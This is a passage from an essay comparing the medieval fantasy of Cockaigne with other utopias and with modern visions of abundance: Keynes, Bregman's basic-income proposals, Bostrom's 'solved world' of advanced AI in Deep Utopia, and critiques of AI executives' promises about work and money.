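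Suppose a village of a hundred households has a bad harvest and is left with grain for eighty. In Cockaigne, loaves would drop from the sky to make up the shortfall, and no household would have to eat less or work harder. Claeys describes this as a fantasy in which desires stay fixed while the means of satisfying them increase without labour.

Arcadia takes its name from a Greek region that poets filled with contented shepherds. Nature there is kind but not lavish, and people want little. The woods provide some nuts and the goats some milk, nobody asks for white bread or ale, and the grain for eighty is enough. (The real Arcadia, DeLong remarks, was so poor that its stronger neighbours largely left it alone.)

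In a perfect moral commonwealth, the harvest is still short, but the villagers become better people. The farmer with a full barn opens it before anyone asks, the miller gives honest measure, and each household takes a smaller share without resentment. The villagers need no new laws because everyone does what a good farmer or miller should.

Villagers who put their hope in the millennium, the thousand-year reign that some Christians expect to follow Christ's return, rely on God to provide food and everything else. They can pray and prepare themselves, but they cannot choose when it will begin.

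In Davis's narrow sense, a utopia takes the harvest and people as they are. A utopian village would expect some people to hoard food or bribe officials, so it would build a public granary, appoint officers to measure out rations, make everyone take a turn at the plough and punish cheats. Wang's *From National Legislation to Social Cooperation* reports Davis's view that utopians idealise organisation, not nature or human beings.

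Davis therefore thought the utopian more "tough-minded". Lyman Tower Sargent quotes this remark in *In defense of utopia* and gives examples of harsh punishments in utopias. The citizens of Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) enslave people for leaving town without permission. In an English dialogue of 1579, a judge who has taken a bribe has his leg sawn off with a wooden saw.

Cockaigne is the only one of the five in which nobody has to do anything about scarcity, even wait for it to end. Its poets assume away ploughing, storing, rationing and quarrels over food, so Cockaigne needs neither good laws nor good behaviour. They also assume that appetites do not grow. A man who wanted a bigger roast pig than his neighbour's would have what Keynes called a relative need, which more pigs for everyone would not satisfy.

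Keynes's forecast combines two of Davis's types. He relied on growth to provide the goods, a slow and laborious version of Cockaigne, and on people being satisfied with enough, as they are in Arcadia. Growth did provide the goods, but people mostly have not become satisfied with enough.

The line between dreamers and planners is less sharp than the village example suggests, and Davis later made a similar point. In *Utopian Moments*, Ramiro Avilés and Davis (2012) write that utopian authors' confidence went together with what may now seem an "alarmingly naïve belief" that they could have limitless access to resources. Utopian writers had thought hard about hoarders and corrupt judges but took much of Cockaigne's plenty for granted.

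### Bregman's land of plenty

The Dutch writer Rutger Bregman thinks that rich countries now have that plenty. His *Utopia for Realists*, published in English in 2016, returns to Cockaigne in its early pages. The Basic Income Earth Network's review quotes the passage, with the usual wine and roast geese, and adds that everyone lounged about together as equals. Bregman then calls the modern rich world the Land of Plenty. Carrol, reviewing the book for the London School of Economics in 2017, lists the signs of a golden age, including record life expectancy, unprecedented wealth and historically few wars, though the claim about wars is less true now. Bregman thinks these countries lack a new aim. His generation seems resigned to being worse off than its parents because "we cannot come up with anything better".

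Bregman complains that people never got the leisure Keynes feared they would not know how to use. BIEN's reviewer goes further and says that people in developed countries work "longer hours than ever". This is wrong, but hours have fallen slowly enough to make the complaint understandable. Bregman also doubts that all this work is worth doing. He cites a poll in which 37 per cent of British workers thought their own jobs pointless, and compares two strikes from around 1970. A strike by New York's rubbish collectors brought the city to a standstill within days, while Ireland's economy kept growing during a bankers' strike that lasted several months. He concludes that wages no longer follow the usefulness of the work, as was also the case in the imaginary country Sachs described.

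Bregman wants a fifteen-hour week and a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone), both funded by higher taxes on capital. He cites trials to argue that people who receive such money do not work much less. In Dauphin, a small Canadian town that had a guaranteed income for four years, hospital admissions fell by around 9 per cent and educational attainment improved. Sachs and Kingsley would have predicted worse. Carrol objects that the trials were small and short, and tested a modest income rather than abundance. Anyone in Dauphin who gave up work would have needed a job again when the money stopped.

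Many people would also be surprised to hear that they live in the land of plenty. BIEN's reviewer, who admires the book, says that technology has greatly improved living conditions "at least for a few", and asks how to make the plenty reach everyone. In the United States, more than one household in ten has trouble affording enough food at some point in the year. The food exists, but unlike the roast geese of Cockaigne, it has to be bought. The beggar at the rich man's door in Friar Michael's song is a better picture of this situation than anything in Cockaigne. Bregman can hardly deny that poverty persists, since he recommends a basic income as the most effective way to fight it.

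## Cockaigne and the solved world of advanced AI

Bregman thinks the rich world has arrived in the land of plenty and needs a new aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from a similar observation but looks much further ahead. His best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), is about how AI far more capable than people might destroy them. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) instead supposes that people develop such AI safely and use it well, and asks what they would then have to live for.

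Bostrom brought up Cockaigne that August in an interview with Spencer Greenberg, *The path to utopia* (Clearer Thinking, 2024). He said that nearly every culture has some notion of a land of plenty. A medieval peasant who did backbreaking work from morning to dusk could be satisfied with a fantasy of continual feasting and unlimited rest. "But now, I think that wouldn't really count for most people," he said, because fridges are full, most workers have weekends and holidays, and some people are bored by having it too easy. Greenberg had heard, though he could not vouch for it, of a tribe who expect an afterlife exactly like this life except that the cows give more milk. Bostrom replied that people in that afterlife might dream of another with sweeter fruit, and then of one with softer beds. After enough of these improvements, they would reach what he calls a solved world, in which technology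 and good government have dealt with the practical problems of life.

Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, a profile of Bostrom for the *Independent*, goes further and says we have finally achieved Cockaigne, at least from a medieval peasant's point of view. This claim is Cuthbertson's, not Bostrom's, and it is harder to defend. Cuthbertson cites full refrigerators and meal-delivery apps, but a courier still has to work to deliver each meal. Bostrom said only that plentiful food no longer amazes most people, which can be true even of people who are behind on their rent.

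Bostrom does not look down on the peasant's wish either. In a passage Smith quotes in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Bostrom grants that brawling, stealing, overeating, drinking and sleeping late may not make the best life, but says it could still be much better than deprivation or endless grind under "some mean and vexatious taskmaster". Hans Sachs wrote a poem to persuade young people of the opposite.

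### Five utopias and an English abbey

Bostrom sorts utopias into five kinds, each of which changes more of human life than the one before. The most familiar kind improves government and culture. Plato's *Republic* and More's *Utopia* are examples, and their citizens still have to grow food. In a post-scarcity utopia, material goods are plentiful, though people may have to work to use them. Shortform's *PDF Summary* of the book gives Cockaigne as a standard example, alongside the predictions of abundance by the American designers Buckminster Fuller and Jacque Fresco. In a post-work utopia, machines do all the jobs, and Bostrom treats Keynes's essay as an early exploration of what people would do then.

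A post-instrumental utopia also eliminates unpaid chores. Smith's example is Bill Gates, who does not need a job but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a post-instrumental world, his teeth would be clean before he thought about them, and a pill or a swarm of tiny robots would keep him fit. Studying would be pointless too, because a machine could edit new skills directly into his brain. Finally, in a plastic utopia, people can reshape their bodies, minds and desires at will, limited only by the laws of physics.

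"Post-scarcity" is an awkward label for Cockaigne, because its inhabitants have also stopped working. By Bostrom's definitions it is at least a post-work utopia, and the self-washing cup in Crates's comedy already belongs in a post-instrumental one.

The English poem in Harley 913 is detailed enough to compare with Bostrom's sequence feature by feature, though he does not make the comparison himself. The land it describes is poorly governed, since the abbot cannot get his monks to evensong by calling them, but its plenty and rest are complete. Most chores have gone too, even lighting the church, though the nuns still row their own boat and the monks still say mass themselves.

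Nobody in Cockaigne dies, so the poet is as ambitious about lifespan as Bostrom, whose utopians might live for an extremely long time. The monks can even fly, but they use this power to chase nuns, and otherwise they have the bodies and appetites of healthy men in 1330. Nobody in the poem gains a better memory or a new sense, or wishes he wanted something else. The poet changed the world to suit people's desires, but the inhabitants of a plastic world could change the desires instead. If they switched off their hunger, they would have little use for the flying geese that Cockaigne offers.

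### Golf after everything is solved

Bostrom compares necessities such as earning the rent to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. He wonders whether people without them would collapse into "contented pleasure blobs". Keynes had a similar fear about people without jobs, but Bostrom considers that problem relatively superficial. In a review that shares the title of Bostrom's book, *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy". Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy conversation, sport, nature and the arts could cope with it.

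"Deep redundancy" is worse because it affects hobbies and family too. An unemployed father can still feel that his children need him. But Bostrom writes that, at the limit of technology, an AI could be a perfect substitute parent, and the father would then slightly harm his child each time he insisted on doing the job himself.

Bostrom has five answers, which he calls rings of defence. The first is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. He told Greenberg that pleasure may be intellectually uninteresting but might also be the most important single thing. The second is rich experience, so that people take their pleasure in something, such as beauty or an understanding of how the world works. The third is activity for its own sake, for which Smith mentions bird-watching, sandcastles and witty banter.

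People in a solved world could create artificial purpose by setting themselves goals that rule out asking the AI to do the work. A golfer, for example, adopts the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes in turn. He could carry the ball to each hole and drop it in, but the goal includes a rule that he may use only a club, so he has to play. The races held by Sachs's idlers have no rule that requires effort. The slowest runner wins, so a contestant can win by lying down.

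The fifth answer is social ties. Suppose that Anna cares about Ben, and Ben wants her to do a certain thing herself. A machine cannot do it for her, because then Ben would not get what he wants. Bostrom admits that the bare example is a bit hokey, but Greenberg offered a better one, in which a wedding speech written by an AI may disappoint the couple, however good it is. Traditions can work the same way. Sending robots to perform a ritual would not count as keeping it up, so the monks of Cockaigne were perhaps right to go on saying mass.

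Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, reads these answers as a series of increasingly strict rules against cheating. Someone who thinks artificial bliss is cheating can appreciate art, and someone who wants a risk of failure can climb Everest, where taking a helicopter to the top already doesn't count. Alexander is less sure about sport, and doubts that weightlifting would still be exciting if a computer could predict from a person's genes and training exactly how much they would lift in two years. This is a good objection to weightlifting, but many people run marathons even though they are certain they won't win.

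Alexander also quotes a passage in which Bostrom defends the simplest pleasures. Bostrom worries that a person who lives long enough might exhaust Shakespeare, or the profound truths that a human mind can grasp. But the pleasure of a nice cup of tea is renewable, and the 162,330th cup, on one's two-hundredth birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. Cockaigne's poets never explain why eternal feasting does not become dull, but Bostrom's point about tea offers a fairly good reason, since it would also apply to roast goose.

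Hammerton thinks Bostrom stops too early. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life requires producing something of value, and people whose efforts are redundant cannot do that. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. He also suggests that if such lives did lack some meaning, their pleasures might make up for it. Hammerton points out that we cannot know whether they would without some account of how much meaning is worth how much pleasure, which Bostrom does not provide. Without that account, a reader could accept every description in the book and still not know whether to want such a life.

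### Bananas and pizza

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the inhabitants of such a future would share Bostrom's worries. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that Bostrom asks how people much like himself, left-leaning academics in rich Western countries, might want to live for eons. In his view, people of other times would find little in the book about what they wanted, such as honour, victory over enemies or countless descendants. Hanson also finds it unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, peaceful and in full control of such a world for long. The blog Bayesian Investor (2024) adds that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and that this might be a better answer than Bostrom's main ones, though he mentions it only briefly.

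Bostrom had given this warning himself. On his blog Hands and Cities, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes a 2015 remark in which Bostrom imagines great apes deciding whether to evolve into humans. The apes list having a lot of bananas as one of the advantages. Bostrom says that we can have unlimited bananas now, "but there is more to the human condition ..."

Carlsmith criticizes what he calls concrete utopias, which people imagine in specific and familiar terms. A friend of his, for example, hopes to spend the far future sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games. Carlsmith does not mention Cockaigne, but his friend's picture is plainly a version of it. He thinks such pictures are too small because they leave out what minds much greater than ours might feel and understand. He sees the opposite danger in "sublime" utopias, which stress how far the future exceeds our understanding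 and can have so little detail that nobody longs for them. He suggests starting from the best moments people have had and imagining much more in the same direction.

The apes were right to want bananas, and the peasant was right to want a full stomach, but they wrongly assumed that a creature with everything on its list would want nothing else. If Hanson is right, purpose could be the same kind of item, which professors in 2024 put at the centre of paradise because they felt short of it. Bostrom can answer that he expects people to reconsider their values in a solved world, and he told Greenberg that he was not trying to sell a particular vision. But people's lists of wants still depend on their own circumstances.

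### Two yachts

Some scarcity would remain even if machines produced goods for almost nothing. Bostrom imagines two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first must lengthen his. Their wish is an example of what Keynes called relative needs, and economists call such a yacht a positional good because it is valued for its rank. Cockaigne has positional goods too, since the monk who sleeps best may hope to become abbot, a post only one monk can hold.

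Land is also limited. Smith reports that Bostrom, building on the economist Fred Hirsch, thinks countries would have to cooperate to control population, because a population that kept growing would eventually use up any amount of wealth. In an earlier essay, Bostrom wrote that even rapid settlement of space could not keep up with uploads (minds copied into computers) if they multiplied freely. The English poet gives a vigorous monk twelve wives a year in a country where nobody dies, but does not explain how the land would hold the growing population.

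Rank might even come to matter more as goods mattered less. *Blahtopias* (Brennan, 2026) quotes Clara Collier's description of the duke of Saint-Simon, who lived in luxury at Versailles and devoted most of his life to disputes about which families could use a certain heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could wear a particular hat in front of dukes. The example is limited as evidence about plenty, because servants and taxpayers supplied the plenty at Versailles and a courtier's rank affected what he could get from the king. Saint-Simon may therefore have had practical reasons to care about rank.

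Bostrom argues that unsatisfied wants will not keep people in work if AI can do everything better and more cheaply. Such wants have kept people working since Keynes wrote, and in Bostrom's phrase, "greed has triumphed over sloth" so far. But people who want more will work for it only if somebody will pay for their work. A billionaire who wants a yacht ten metres longer would have machines build it.

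The argument depends on machines being plentiful as well as capable. If computers and robots were scarce, people could still find work doing whatever the machines weren't available to do, though the pay might be too low to live on. Bostrom allows for some exceptions even if machines are plentiful. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he names priests, prostitutes and politicians, whose clients may insist on a human being.

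### Who would own the geese

The heads of AI companies have made promises on this scale with much earlier dates. Elon Musk speaks of a "universal high income". Fortune (2026) reported his forecast that work will be optional within ten or twenty years, much as some people grow vegetables they could buy because they enjoy it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, talks of "radical abundance", and *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that he expects people to begin settling the galaxy in 2030. These promises concern abundance in general and do not mention Cockaigne.

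Musk's gardener could have bought his vegetables, but only because he had money. Musk predicts that money will disappear as a concept once machines can meet every need. Arab News' *The dangerous illusion of Elon Musk's cashless AI Utopia* (2026) compares this with the moneyless society that the Bolsheviks hoped for. Bostrom's yachts illustrate the difficulty. If two families want the same house by the sea, they need some way to settle who gets it, and the usual way is a price. Musk also predicts that within a decade or two people won't need to save for old age. In reply, Schrager's *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026) accepts that AI will probably make Americans richer but denies that it can suspend the basic laws of economics. Anyone who doesn't save because of Musk's prediction is relying on the owners of the machines to be generous.

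Fortune (2026) reported in July that the investor Vinod Khosla, who has promoted AI abundance himself, accepted Musk's forecast that money would not matter in 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance." In the *New Yorker*, Cassidy asks what happens if the benefits go mostly to the companies and investors that own the technology. Smith likewise complains that *Deep Utopia* mostly neglects class. Bostrom writes that with sufficiently advanced automation, capital becomes a substitute for labour. If so, people with only their labour to sell will have nothing that anyone needs to buy. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, Hughes (2026) wants democratic movements to take control of AI and robotics from what he calls corporate monarchs and build a post-scarcity world with them.

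The English poet avoided the question by giving the pies to everyone in common. Musk's promise of a high income for all resembles this, but whoever pays that income could stop paying it. Google DeepMind has begun to publish work on the problem, including an essay by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas on the website of its DeepMind Institute that evaluates eleven policies for managing the economic disruption AI might bring.

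In *Every Era Gets Its Utopia. Ours Comes With an App*, Crouch (2026) suspects that talk of abundance serves mainly to justify what technology companies are doing now, such as building data centres and avoiding regulation. He compares AI agents to *shabtis*, the figurines that Egyptians buried with the dead to work for them in the afterlife. His suspicion is reasonable, but a forecast that benefits the people who make it can still be correct.

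The essay *Celebrating Worthlessness* explicitly names Cockaigne and calls for its return. It draws on the writer Douglas Rushkoff's idea that if billionaires replace most workers with AI, those workers will be worthless to capitalism and therefore free to build something of their own. The essay argues that Cockaigne was partly a memory of life after the Black Death. The plague killed some 40 per cent of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, so the surviving peasants could demand better wages, refuse rents and put meat on the table.

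The French fabliau and the English poem are both older than the plague, which counts against this as an explanation of where Cockaigne came from. The comparison with AI is even weaker. Peasants gained power after 1350 because lords were short of workers, whereas AI that could do workers' jobs would leave employers with far more workers than they needed. The essay's recommendations also differ from life in Cockaigne. People would have to form communities and relearn empathy and trust, which would be hard by the essay's own account. It ends with the promise that "then we'd get to work," but Sachs's Schlaraffenland would have turned away people who wanted to work.
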